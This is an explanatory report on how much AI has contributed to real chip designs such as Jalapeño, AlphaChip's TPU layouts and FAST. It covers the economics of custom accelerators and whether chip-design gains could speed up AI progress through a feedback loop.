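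In November 2026, OpenAI called the circuit changes to Jalapeño's compute blocks "expert-level design improvements". It also said it had used its models to improve processor cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and to design one from a specification.

An experienced team and an experienced partner probably explain more of Jalapeño's speed than AI does. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to develop. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis say in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that design work began in mid-2024 and that about 16 months passed between the first hiring and tape-out. A new high-performance chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, so the saving could be anywhere from two to fifteen months, depending on which starting point the usual figure assumes. Brockman credits the models with saving weeks.

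OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to its laboratories, where they ran their InferenceX benchmark on the finished Jalapeño chip. On several leading open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI claims up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of an Nvidia flagship and up to 3.6 times lower latency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. If the kilowatts refer only to the chips' rated power, Jalapeño has up to about 0.95 times the Nvidia chip's throughput (1.9 × 700 ÷ 1,400) and uses half the power.

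A gain of 1.9 times is about as large as the gain from a hardware generation, but it is measured for the whole chip. Jalapeño only runs trained models, while Nvidia's GPU is also built for training and scientific work. Specialisation alone can produce a difference of this size. TPU v4 had 2.2 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's A100 on the same process node, and Google published its first AlphaChip paper only in the year TPU v4 entered service. To isolate the AI models' contribution to the gain, OpenAI would have to compare Jalapeño with a version that used the engineers' original circuits.

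It was unclear whether Jalapeño had shipped by early December 2026. Shilov reported that deployment would start in late 2026, and OpenAI plans to install the chips at gigawatt scale over several generations.

### Physical layout

AlphaChip, a layout program from Google, has the longest record in shipped accelerators. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Nature*, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Engineers divide a large chip into blocks, each of which contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and up to millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros determine how far signals have to travel. AlphaChip works on one block at a time:

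1. It receives a list of the block's components and the connections between them.
2. A neural network places the macros one after another on a grid.
3. A conventional method arranges groups of small cells around the macros.
4. The program scores the finished layout and uses the score to train the network.

The score rewards short wires and penalises crowding:

score = −(estimated wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

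Congestion measures how many wires must share the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set the weight of each. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network on older TPU blocks to prepare it for a new one. They reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

*How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2024) reports AlphaChip's results on three TPUs. The last column compares AlphaChip's layouts with those of Google's own engineers.

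| TPU | Year | Blocks that AlphaChip placed | Average reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 2024 | 25 | 6.2% |

The number of blocks and the reduction both grew with each chip. Google also used AlphaChip on other chips, including its Axion server processor, and says that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, adapted the program for its own designs. But nobody outside Google can repeat the TPU comparison, because the blocks are secret. If Google used AlphaChip's layout only where it beat the engineers' version, the averages leave out the blocks where AlphaChip did worse.

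### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubt that reinforcement learning lays out chips better than older methods do. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) used public circuits to compare Google's released code with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that make the layout worse. Both generally did better than Google's code.

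Cheng and colleagues also found that the code took component positions from a commercial layout tool as input and produced worse results without them. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made similar criticisms in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and argued that the *Nature* paper left out too much for others to reproduce its results.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) is Google's reply. They object that Cheng and colleagues did not train the network on earlier blocks, although learning from experience is the main idea of the method. They also say that the test used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather training experience, half as many GPUs, and circuits for much older process nodes than current TPUs use. According to Google, the commercial tool's positions served only to group the small cells, and the network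 that places the macros never saw them. They also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells layout tools.

The objection about training is serious, because a method that learns from experience should do worse without it. But Cheng and colleagues could not have repeated the original procedure exactly, because Google had not released a trained network when they ran their test and its training blocks were secret. *Nature* added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the criticism. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Kahng retracted in 2023 a favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021.

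The dispute matters less for the record of shipped hardware than for the science. It is about whether AlphaChip beats other layout programs, while Google's figures for the three TPUs compare AlphaChip with engineers. If the critics are right, Google might have got equally short wires from a program that uses less compute, but the TPUs would still contain layouts that a computer chose.

### What shorter wires are worth

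Shorter wires save energy because they have less capacitance to charge. But a 6.2% reduction in wire length cuts a chip's total energy use by less than 6.2%, because the chip also uses energy to do arithmetic and read its memories, and loses some to current that leaks through idle transistors.

Suppose, hypothetically, that wires use 30% of a block's power. Making them 6.2% shorter saves 1.9% of the block's power. If the blocks that AlphaChip placed use half of the chip's power, that is 0.9% of the chip's power. The percentage would be smaller still if the total included power used by external memory.

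The total wire length also counts all wires equally, although some carry a signal in almost every clock cycle and others rarely do. Clock speed depends on the slowest path through the circuit, so shortening a wire on that path could let the chip run faster or at a lower voltage, a larger gain than the wire's length suggests, while shortening other wires leaves the clock speed unchanged.

In the *Nature* paper's results, wire length and estimated power were only loosely connected. On one of its five TPU blocks, AlphaChip's wires were about 4% shorter than the engineers', but the estimated power was 1% to 2% higher. On another, the wires were very slightly longer and the estimated power was 4% lower.

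As a rough upper limit, if wires used all of Trillium's power and AlphaChip had shortened every wire by 6.2%, performance per watt at the same speed and voltage would have risen by a factor of only 1.07 (1 ÷ 0.938). Google Cloud puts Trillium's total gain over TPU v5e at a factor of 1.67, so nearly all of it must have come from other sources.

### Using a finished chip

The gains are larger when a search changes how software uses a chip. Searches on TPU v4 achieved 1.2 times the performance of an expert's configuration for GPT-3 and 2.3 times that of a novice's for another language model, and they sped up a recommendation model by more than 10%. For language models, the 1.2 figure is more informative, since a company that trains a large one can usually find an expert. It is also one of the easier figures for outsiders to test, because OpenAI has published GPT-3's structure and Google rents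 out TPU v4s. Outsiders could not repeat the recommendation model result because that model is private.

How much a company gains from a new hardware generation can depend on how it searches for networks. TPU v4i has up to 3 times the peak speed of TPU v2, but Li and Jouppi found that EfficientNets ran only 1.3 times as fast on it as on TPU v2. EfficientNet-X, a family of image networks that Google found by searching for a good fit with its chips, ran 2.6 times as fast. EfficientNet also came from a search, but that search did not properly account for the hardware. EfficientNet-X needs about twice as much arithmetic as EfficientNet, yet it is 1.5 to 2 times as fast on TPU v3 and Nvidia's V100, with similar accuracy. In Google's own image projects, the search and its networks improved efficiency by up to about 40%.

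AlphaEvolve's measured savings come from software rather than from its circuit. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% on average, which shortened the training run by 1%. The last two figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of the training time.

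The same dilution applies to OpenAI's software results on Jalapeño. Tenten, a software company, reports that AI-written code for selected parts of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This speedup came from the code, not the chip's design. The parts were attention and mixture-of-experts blocks, which take up much of a language model's running time, so the effect on the whole model could be substantial. OpenAI's models also helped engineers get three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although none was in the chip's original specification.

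### The public record

The table lists the main cases by what the AI chose. "Whole chip only" means outsiders have tested the finished product but not the part AI contributed.

| What the AI chose | Hardware | Reported gain | Who reports it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | No known product | | | |
| **Circuit** | | | | |
| AlphaEvolve | Unnamed TPU, "upcoming" in 2025 | No figure | Google | No |
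| PrefixRL | Nvidia Hopper GPUs, 2022 | 25% less area for one adder | Nvidia | No |
| OpenAI's models | Jalapeño, 2026, deployment just beginning | "Significant" area reductions | OpenAI | Whole chip only |
| OpenAI's models | AMD's next flagship GPU, not yet released | 14% in PPA | OpenAI and AMD | No |
| **Layout** | | | | |
| AlphaChip | TPU v5e, TPU v5p and Trillium, 2023–24 | Wires 3.2% to 6.2% shorter | Google | Only the method, on other circuits |
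| **Use of a finished chip** | | | | |
| Configuration search | TPU v4, in service since 2020 | 1.2× over an expert, 2.3× over a novice | Google | Partly |
| Network search | TPU v4, in service since 2020 | Over 10% on a recommendation model | Google | No |
| Network search | TPUs in Google's image projects, by 2022 | Up to about 40% in efficiency | Google | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's data centres, by 2025 | 0.7% of computing resources; 1% of Gemini's training time | Google | No |
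| OpenAI's models | Jalapeño, 2026 | 1.5× to 1.8× on selected blocks | OpenAI | Whole chip only |

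## Why are few searched designs built?

A searched design's advantage over the next general-purpose chip may be small. Turning a simulated design into a product also takes much more work, and the workload can change in the meantime. Development cost is a smaller problem and no longer stops the largest AI companies, which use so many chips that a modest gain can pay for an expensive custom design.

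### When a custom chip pays for itself

Zhang and colleagues estimated the return on investment (ROI) from building a FAST design. They assumed that a company moves a workload from its old chips to new ones that do the same amount of work:

ROI = old cost × (S − 1) ÷ (S × development cost)

The old cost is the total cost of ownership of the old chips over three years, and S is the improvement in performance per unit of total cost of ownership. Development cost covers engineers' time, licences for bought-in circuits, and masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print a chip's layers. An ROI above 1 means a profit.

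The new chips do the same work for 1/S of the old cost, so an S of 1.5 saves a third of that cost and an S of 100 saves 99%. Because the saving can never exceed the old cost, the number of chips replaced soon matters more than the size of the improvement. For example, replacing 8,000 old chips at an S of 1.5 saves the cost of 2,667 of them, while replacing 2,000 at an S of 100 saves the cost of only 1,980.

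Setting the ROI to 1 gives the break-even volume:

break-even volume = (development cost ÷ cost of one old chip) × S ÷ (S − 1)

Zhang and colleagues' designs specialised for one network break even at volumes from 2,164 chips (EfficientNet-B7, a 3.91-fold gain) to 3,534 (BERT with short inputs, a 1.84-fold gain). These figures imply that developing a chip costs as much as owning about 1,610 old ones. The shared design for five networks breaks even at 2,792 chips, which fits its 2.4-fold gain but not the 2.82 printed beside it in the paper.

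TPU costs are secret, so the team used the price of Nvidia's A100, about $25,000 per chip as part of a server. At that price, 1,610 chips cost $40 million before electricity. The team assumed 65 engineer-years of work, the average for the research chip Simba (12.5) and Tesla's self-driving chip (117). At $396,000 per engineer-year, including overheads, that work costs $26 million, roughly 60% of the development cost. If a FAST design took as much work as Tesla's chip, the break-even volumes would rise by about half.

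The estimate also treats a gain in Perf/TDP as an equal gain in performance per unit of total cost. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two closely correlated, but their own prices give reason to doubt this. At 10.84 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 400-watt A100 running constantly for three years uses about $1,100 of electricity, less than 5% of its purchase price. A design that saved only power would therefore save little money. To save much, it would also have to cost less to make for the same speed, as the much smaller FAST-Small probably would.

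### Whether cost is still the obstacle

These prices date from 2021. Masks and design work cost more on newer process nodes, but companies rarely publish what they pay. A deliberately high guess can still show how much the increase matters. Suppose development now costs $1 billion, more than 20 times the original estimate, and the old chip is Ironwood. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, or about $27,000 over three years.

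| Improvement (S) | Old cost saved | Break-even, 2021 estimate | Break-even, $1 billion development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9× (FAST design for EfficientNet-B7) | 74% | 2,200 chips | 50,000 chips |
| 2.4× (FAST's shared design) | 58% | 2,800 | 63,000 |
| 1.4× (shared design after corrections) | 29% | 5,600 | 130,000 |
| 1.1× | 9% | 18,000 | 410,000 |

A TPU 8t pod contains 9,600 chips, so 130,000 chips would fill about 14 pods. Google also plans to make nearly two million units of a custom memory processor that works alongside TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips*. If a company replaced two million chips that each cost as much as Ironwood, a 2% improvement would cover a $1 billion development cost. At that scale, even the small gains from AI-designed circuits and layouts are worth having, and humans still design the overall architecture.

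Some deployments were already large enough in 2021 to justify the cost of a custom chip. Zhang and colleagues note that Microsoft had more than a million FPGAs in its data centres and that Google had tens of thousands of servers with video-conversion chips. Cost alone therefore probably doesn't explain why no FAST design seems to have reached production. Cost is still a serious obstacle for a small company, or for a workload that needs only a few thousand chips.

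The table's last row shows why the choice of baseline matters. Google was developing TPU v4 anyway, so the relevant S was the searched design's improvement over TPU v4, not over TPU v3. After corrections, that improvement is small or nonexistent. If there is no improvement (S = 1), no volume is large enough to recover the development cost.

### One general chip or several specialised ones

Suppose a company runs each of FAST's five networks on 2,000 old chips. Five specialised designs would give the best performance per watt, but each would lose money under the 2021 estimate, because the lowest break-even volume is 2,164 chips. One shared design would replace all 10,000 chips. It would save the cost of about 5,800 old chips, and developing it would cost the equivalent of 1,610, an ROI of 3.6.

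The shared design is the better choice because the company pays for development once instead of five times, while Perf/TDP falls by only about 15%. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the shared design may be more profitable. The same reasoning supports adding more workloads, until the chip resembles a general-purpose accelerator and loses much of the gain from specialisation.

With 100,000 old chips per network, the result reverses. The five specialised designs would save the cost of about 320,000 old chips, against 290,000 for the shared design, and the extra development would cost only as much as 6,400 old chips. Larger volumes therefore favour more specialised chips, provided the workloads last.

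### From a simulated design to a product

FAST's designs can't train networks or work in groups, which rules out most of what Google does with its training TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues sampled the groups of chips that TPU v4 users requested on one day in November 2022. Only 2.1% were single chips, and about 71% had at least 64 chips. Large language models often need several chips to run, even after training.

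Making chips work in large groups also requires designing the system around them. A TPU v4 supercomputer has 48 optical switches that route around failed parts. Without them, its host servers would have to be available 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run at a reasonable speed. A search that included the whole system would have to simulate the network, the failures and the ways of dividing a model among chips, so each trial would take longer.

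A product also needs a compiler, the software that turns a neural network into instructions for the chip. FAST's simulator only has to find a good schedule for each target network, but a real compiler has to handle networks that nobody has invented yet. Established chips also keep improving through software, as Nvidia's GB300 racks did. A new chip with immature software could therefore easily lose a 1.4-fold hardware advantage. AI may make this software easier to develop, since OpenAI's models helped engineers with the software for Jalapeño.

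Verification, or checking that a circuit always gives the right results, is another large step. If engineers find an error only after manufacture, fixing it can mean new masks and months of delay. Agents that write RTL don't yet remove this problem, since most of the accepted designs that Wang and colleagues retested failed at least once.

Tesla's production chip took nine times as many engineer-years as Simba, a research chip. This gives a rough idea of how much more work a production chip takes, although Tesla's chip also contains much more than an AI accelerator.

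### Workloads that change

Google's record of what its TPUs run shows how quickly a chip's intended workload can shrink. Jouppi and colleagues give the share of TPUs used for each type of network:

| Type of network | 2016, inference | 2019, training and inference | 2020, inference | 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
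| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The share of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, rose from 21% in 2019 to 57% in 2022. Convolutional networks, which include EfficientNet, FAST's best case, fell from 24% to 12%. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, almost disappeared. Four of the five networks that FAST's shared design serves are convolutional or recurrent, and the combined share of those two types fell from 45% to 14%.

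The fall is probably smaller for inference (running trained models), which is all that FAST's designs do. The 2019 figures cover both training and inference, while the 2022 figures cover only training. In the two columns that cover only inference, the share of convolutional networks rose from 5% in 2016 to 18% in 2020. Even if their share falls, the number of chips running them can rise as the fleet grows, and the return on a custom design depends on that number.

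Transformer workloads also changed. Large language models first appear as a separate group in Google's 2022 figures, and FAST-Large would be poorly suited to generating text with them.

When a workload shrinks, the company can move a general-purpose chip to other work, while a specialised chip may sit idle. If development and electricity cost nothing, a specialised chip is cheaper only when its workload lasts longer than 1/S of the chip's life. Over a three-year life, that is 26 months for an S of 1.4, 15 months for 2.4 and 9 months for 3.9. These months are counted from when the chip enters service, so the company has to predict before the design is finished whether the workload will last that long.

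### The case for specialising now

Transformers' growing share of the work also strengthens the case for specialised chips. In 2019, no type of network used more than 27% of Google's TPUs, so a chip built for one type would have served a minority of the work. A chip for large language models now has a much bigger market. Many of these models share their main operations, such as attention and mixture-of-experts layers, so a new model doesn't necessarily need a new kind of chip.

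Google split its eighth TPU generation into training and inference chips, and OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip only for inference. Anthropic has held preliminary talks with Samsung about chips of its own, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026).

In July 2026 Google also signed an agreement with the chip company Marvell to develop custom products that work with its TPUs. According to Verdict, these include inference accelerators, network controllers and hardware that computes close to memory. Google receives the right to buy Marvell shares in stages as its purchases grow. Futurum Group's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* puts the maximum at $120 billion of purchases through Marvell's 2033 fiscal year. Google has not committed to buying that much, but even a small part of it would pay for several specialised designs.

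These deals show that specialisation can be profitable, but not that automated search chose the designs. An architect who knows that a chip will run only language models can leave out unnecessary hardware without a search program.

### Google's "Frozen v2"

The most specialised chip that Google is reportedly considering is "Frozen v2", which would have parts of Gemini's architecture built into its circuits. The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* revealed the project in July 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. Google employees working on the chip projected that it could produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPU. The projection is internal and the chip is unfinished, so this is weaker evidence than even a published simulation.

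An earlier version would also have fixed Gemini's weights in the silicon. Google dropped that idea because the chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and become outdated too quickly, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. Frozen v2 could load new weights, but it would remain useful only as long as Google kept the same basic architecture. The start-up Taalas goes further by wiring a model's weights into the chip, so each major new model requires a new chip design, as Zafar (2026) points out in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon*.

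Google has neither confirmed nor denied the Frozen v2 project, and in August Futurum Group still called it a "reported" chip. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told CNBC that "not every project moves into production", according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet stock pops on report it’s developing a more efficient AI chip*. The Decoder describes Frozen v2 as a trial of specialised chips, with deployment from 2028 and smaller production volumes than the TPU line. Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley expects limited production in 2027 and a broader increase in 2028.

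The projected gain appears to come from specialisation. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) attributes it to doing fewer calculations and moving less data. None of these reports mentions automated search. Morgan Stanley expects the chip to rely on on-chip memory, which would avoid the large amount of energy needed to fetch weights from HBM. But a model with 400 billion 4-bit weights needs 200 GB, which is the combined on-chip memory of about 520 TPU 8i chips. Unless Frozen v2 has far more memory per chip, a large model would have to be spread over hundreds of chips, and the links between them would use some of the energy saved.

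Part of the gain may also come from ordinary progress between generations. The Information doesn't specify whether the baseline is the newest TPU in 2026 or the newest when Frozen v2 launches. If it is the 2026 chip, two years of improvement at the usual 1.4 times a year would account for a factor of 2, leaving a factor of 3 to 5 for specialisation.

A gain that large would reduce the risk that a changing workload poses to a specialized chip. If cost per token fell by as much as power per token, Frozen v2 would need to stay useful for only 4 to 6 months of a three-year life to beat a general chip, excluding development costs. Fixing more of Gemini's architecture in the circuits could make the chip more efficient, but a new model could then make it obsolete sooner. A design search could help Google decide how much to fix, which it had not yet done when The Decoder described the project.

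## Could design gains feed a self-reinforcing loop in AI progress?

Design gains could feed a self-reinforcing loop in AI progress, but only slowly, because each pass requires manufacturing new chips and takes about two and a half to four and a half years. To raise the growth rate permanently, the gains would also have to recur in every chip generation, and no design search has shown that they do. The speed-up in AI development that researchers reported in late 2026 came mainly from software. Better chips could still add to that speed-up, because software research runs on them.

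### The steps and their delays

In this loop, a better AI model helps engineers design a better chip. A factory makes the chip, a company installs it in large numbers, and the extra computing power helps researchers train the next model.

| Step | Time now | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 18 to 36 months | Most of it |
| Manufacture, packaging, testing and first installation | About 12 months | A little |
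| Training a new model | 1 to 6 months | Partly |
| Whole loop | 31 to 54 months | |

The design time comes from Krishna and colleagues, who also say the work costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people. The 12 months are an estimate based on OpenAI's Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis' account suggests the chip taped out in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to first deploy it in late 2026. The training time is also a rough figure. Google says it built TPU 8t to cut the time it takes to develop a leading model from months to weeks.

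If AI cut the design step to one month and nothing else changed, the loop would take 14 to 19 months and run 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast. Eliminating the remaining month of design would make little difference. AI can help a factory waste fewer chips and schedule its machines better, but a wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps in order.

There is good evidence that better AI speeds up design. With language models released in April 2026 and a rebuilt system around them, Krishna and colleagues' agents handled tasks 80 times larger than in December 2025. Most of the agents' effort went into checking the circuits and making them fast enough, which also take up much of a human team's time. But the agents couldn't learn by building and testing chips. The masks for a 2 nm chip cost more than $30 million, so mistakes are expensive as well as slow to fix.

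A company can have several generations of chips in development at once, so it can improve its chips more often than once every three years even if the loop takes three years. The delay determines how old the AI that helped design a chip is by the time the chip enters service. If a chip enters service in December 2026 after 30 to 48 months of design and manufacture, its engineers started work between December 2022 and June 2024. Krishna and colleagues' agents built their first simple processor at least 18 months after such a chip's engineers started work.

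New chips also take time to affect a company's total computing power. If they are 1.4 times as efficient as the old ones and get 40% of the company's electricity in their first year, total computing power rises by a factor of only 1.16 (0.6 + 0.4 × 1.4).

### A one-off gain or faster growth

A single better design raises efficiency once, and efficiency then grows at the old rate from a higher level. Efficiency usually grows 1.4-fold a year, so the 2.4-fold gain from FAST's shared design equals 2.6 years of ordinary progress, and the corrected 1.4-fold gain equals one year.

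For the rate itself to rise, search would have to beat human designers in every generation. As an upper bound, suppose that a new TPU appears every two years and that better manufacturing always contributes a factor of 1.5. Human designers contribute 1.8, the higher estimate for TPU v4, while search contributes 2.4:

human design: 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 per generation, or √2.7 = 1.6 per year

search: 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6 per generation, or √3.6 = 1.9 per year

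After ten years, chips from the search would be about 600 times as efficient as those at the start, and chips from human designers about 140 times. Efficiency would double every 13 months with search instead of every 17, but neither doubling time would get shorter. In a self-reinforcing loop, each generation of AI would have to find larger gains than the one before, or find them sooner.

A search probably could not find a factor of 2.4 each time. The corrected figure for FAST is 1.4, slightly below the 1.5 that human designers likely contributed to TPU v4, so replacing the designers with the search might slow progress down. Much of FAST's gain also came from using idle hardware. FAST-Large already uses 61% of its arithmetic capacity on EfficientNet-B7, so using the rest would add a factor of at most 1.6 and exhaust that source of gains.

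More likely, search would add 10% to what engineers achieve in each generation, about what AI agents gained on working designs in AIChipBench. Annual growth in efficiency would then rise from 1.40 to 1.47 times. After ten years, chips would be 1.6 times as efficient as without the search.

### When a loop accelerates and when it fades

Economists often model research with an equation in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For chips, it can take this form:

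growth rate of H = c × R^λ ÷ H^β

- H is the efficiency of chips, or computing per watt.
- R is the amount of research done per year.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the rate of progress. A lower value means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as H rises.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

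If R stays the same, growth slows as H rises. If R grows steadily, efficiency also settles into steady growth, at the rate where the two effects cancel:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of H

The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its electricity supply is fixed. Chips that are twice as efficient can then run twice as much AI research, so R grows in proportion to H:

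growth rate of H = c × H^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and every improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, the loop fades, although efficiency keeps rising. The table shows how long each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years:

| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5 | 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| r = 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
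| r = 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The best-known estimate of r for chips comes from economic history. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research effort had to rise 18-fold to sustain that pace. That is about 21 doublings of density for 4.2 doublings of research, so r is about 5. Efficiency has grown more slowly than density. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of 2.7 years for computers since 2000 and for GPUs over the 15 years before the study. With that doubling time and the same growth in research, r is about 4.

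An r of 4 or 5 would make the loop accelerate strongly, but it describes the whole semiconductor industry, including the research that made transistors smaller. A design search can contribute only the part of the gain that comes from design. Among the Bitcoin-mining chips that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, design accounted for a factor of 1.7 in a 510-fold gain, or 9% on a logarithmic scale. Google's engineers put the share at 60% for the step from TPU v3 to TPU v4. If research on design grew as fast as chip research in general, r for design alone would be between 0.3 and 2.3. The low end is more plausible for a mature product line, because the 60% figure comes from an early step in Google's TPU line.

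AI also can't do all the research, because chip companies need test wafers, laboratory equipment and people to run them. One way to include these is to write R as (AI research)^s × (everything else)^(1 − s), where s is AI's share. If everything else stays fixed, the loop accelerates only when r × s is above 1. That requires an AI share above 43% if r is 2.3, and is impossible if r is 0.3. In this formula, more AI research can always make up for a lack of test wafers, which is optimistic.

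The model also leaves out the delay between tape-out and installation. With an r of 5, the third doubling would take eight months, which is shorter than that delay. Manufacturing would therefore slow the loop long before efficiency rose as sharply as the equation predicts.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Chips are only one route by which AI could speed up its own progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates how far each could raise effective computing power before it reaches physical limits:

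| Loop | What AI improves | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Chip design and manufacturing methods | About 100 times with current technology, a million times or more with new kinds of chip |
| Chip production | The number of chips | About 100,000 times with energy available on Earth |

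Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the software figure is the least certain. That figure comes from comparing the computing needed to train a hypothetical future model with the computing a human brain does over a lifetime of learning, then adding allowances for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. The production figure is based on the assumptions that AI's share of the world's electricity rises 100-fold and that solar power on Earth multiplies the energy supply by 3,000.

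The software loop can run without the chip technology and chip production loops. A company can test a new training method on its existing chips in days or weeks. The production loop is slow because it needs new factories and power stations. The chip technology loop is slower than software but faster than production, and design search covers only the part of it before tape-out.

Goldie and Mirhoseini, the founders of Ricursive Intelligence, make the main case for a loop through chip design. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) summarises it as AI designing better chips, which will lead to better AI, and so on. In Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Goldie's argument is more about speed than the size of the gains. A chip takes two to three years to design, and algorithms have moved on by the time it is ready. Ricursive wants to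 cut this to weeks so that chips and AI can develop together. The founders make a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, though Sequoia is an investor in the company.

Goldie is right about the problem. Google says it split TPU 8 into training and inference chips based on a forecast made several years earlier. Google predicted the demand correctly, but designing a more specialised chip requires a more detailed forecast.

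Faster design would make a specialised chip less risky. A specialised chip that is 1.4 times as good as a general one has to stay useful for about 26 months of a three-year life to be worth using. Design and manufacture take 30 to 48 months, so the workload has to last 56 to 74 months from the start of the project. If design took one month and manufacture and installation took 12, the workload would have to last only 39 months. Companies could then build designs that are too risky today, even if the search didn't find better ones.

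Designing a chip in weeks remains a goal. Even if Ricursive reaches it, the factory would still need most of a year.

### Factories and physics

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled labour as the main limit on the growth of chip manufacturing. They conclude that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That limit is very loose, since a million Rubin GPUs running at their peak 16-bit speed would need about eight million years to reach it. The finding about labour is more useful, because better AI could partly relieve the shortage by taking over some of the engineering. People would still have to build the factories and maintain the machines.

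Physics sets a firmer limit on efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all current processors. Their calculation covers the energy needed to switch transistors, to charge wires and to make up for leaking current. For the transistors, they multiplied two quantities:

- Switching one transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.
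- A 4-bit operation has to switch at least 30 to 3,000 transistors.

Transistors alone would therefore allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Wires lower this limit. Their capacitance per unit length has barely fallen in one or two decades, and better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of about four at most. With all three sources of loss included, the central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues put this at about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

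Rubin's published peak is 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, or 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The central estimate of the limit is 240 to 310 times higher. Chips would reach it in 16 or 17 years if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, or in about nine years in the upper-bound case, where it grows by a factor of 3.6 every two years. The 600-fold gain over ten years is therefore possible only if the true limit is well above the central estimate.

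Design can't supply most of that remaining gain. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times what the multiplier needs. Designers can remove some of this overhead by making the chip more specialised, but only once. The energy saving would be smaller than tenfold, since idle transistors use little power.

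Computers could in principle be more efficient than CMOS allows. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, or about three million times the efficiency of current chips. Engineers would have to invent a new kind of device to approach that limit. A program that rearranges the memories and multipliers of existing chips can't invent one, though AI could help with the research.

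### What performance per watt buys

The value of an efficient chip depends on what the company is short of. If it can buy as much electricity as it wants, higher performance per watt mainly lowers the electricity bill, which is small compared with the price of the chips. If electricity is the limit, higher performance per watt gives the company more computing power:

computing power = electricity supply × performance per watt

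Google says power has become "a binding constraint" in today's data centres, along with the supply of chips, so even a modest design gain is valuable. A 100-megawatt site that switches to chips with 1.4 times the performance per watt gains as much computing capacity as it would from another 40 megawatts.

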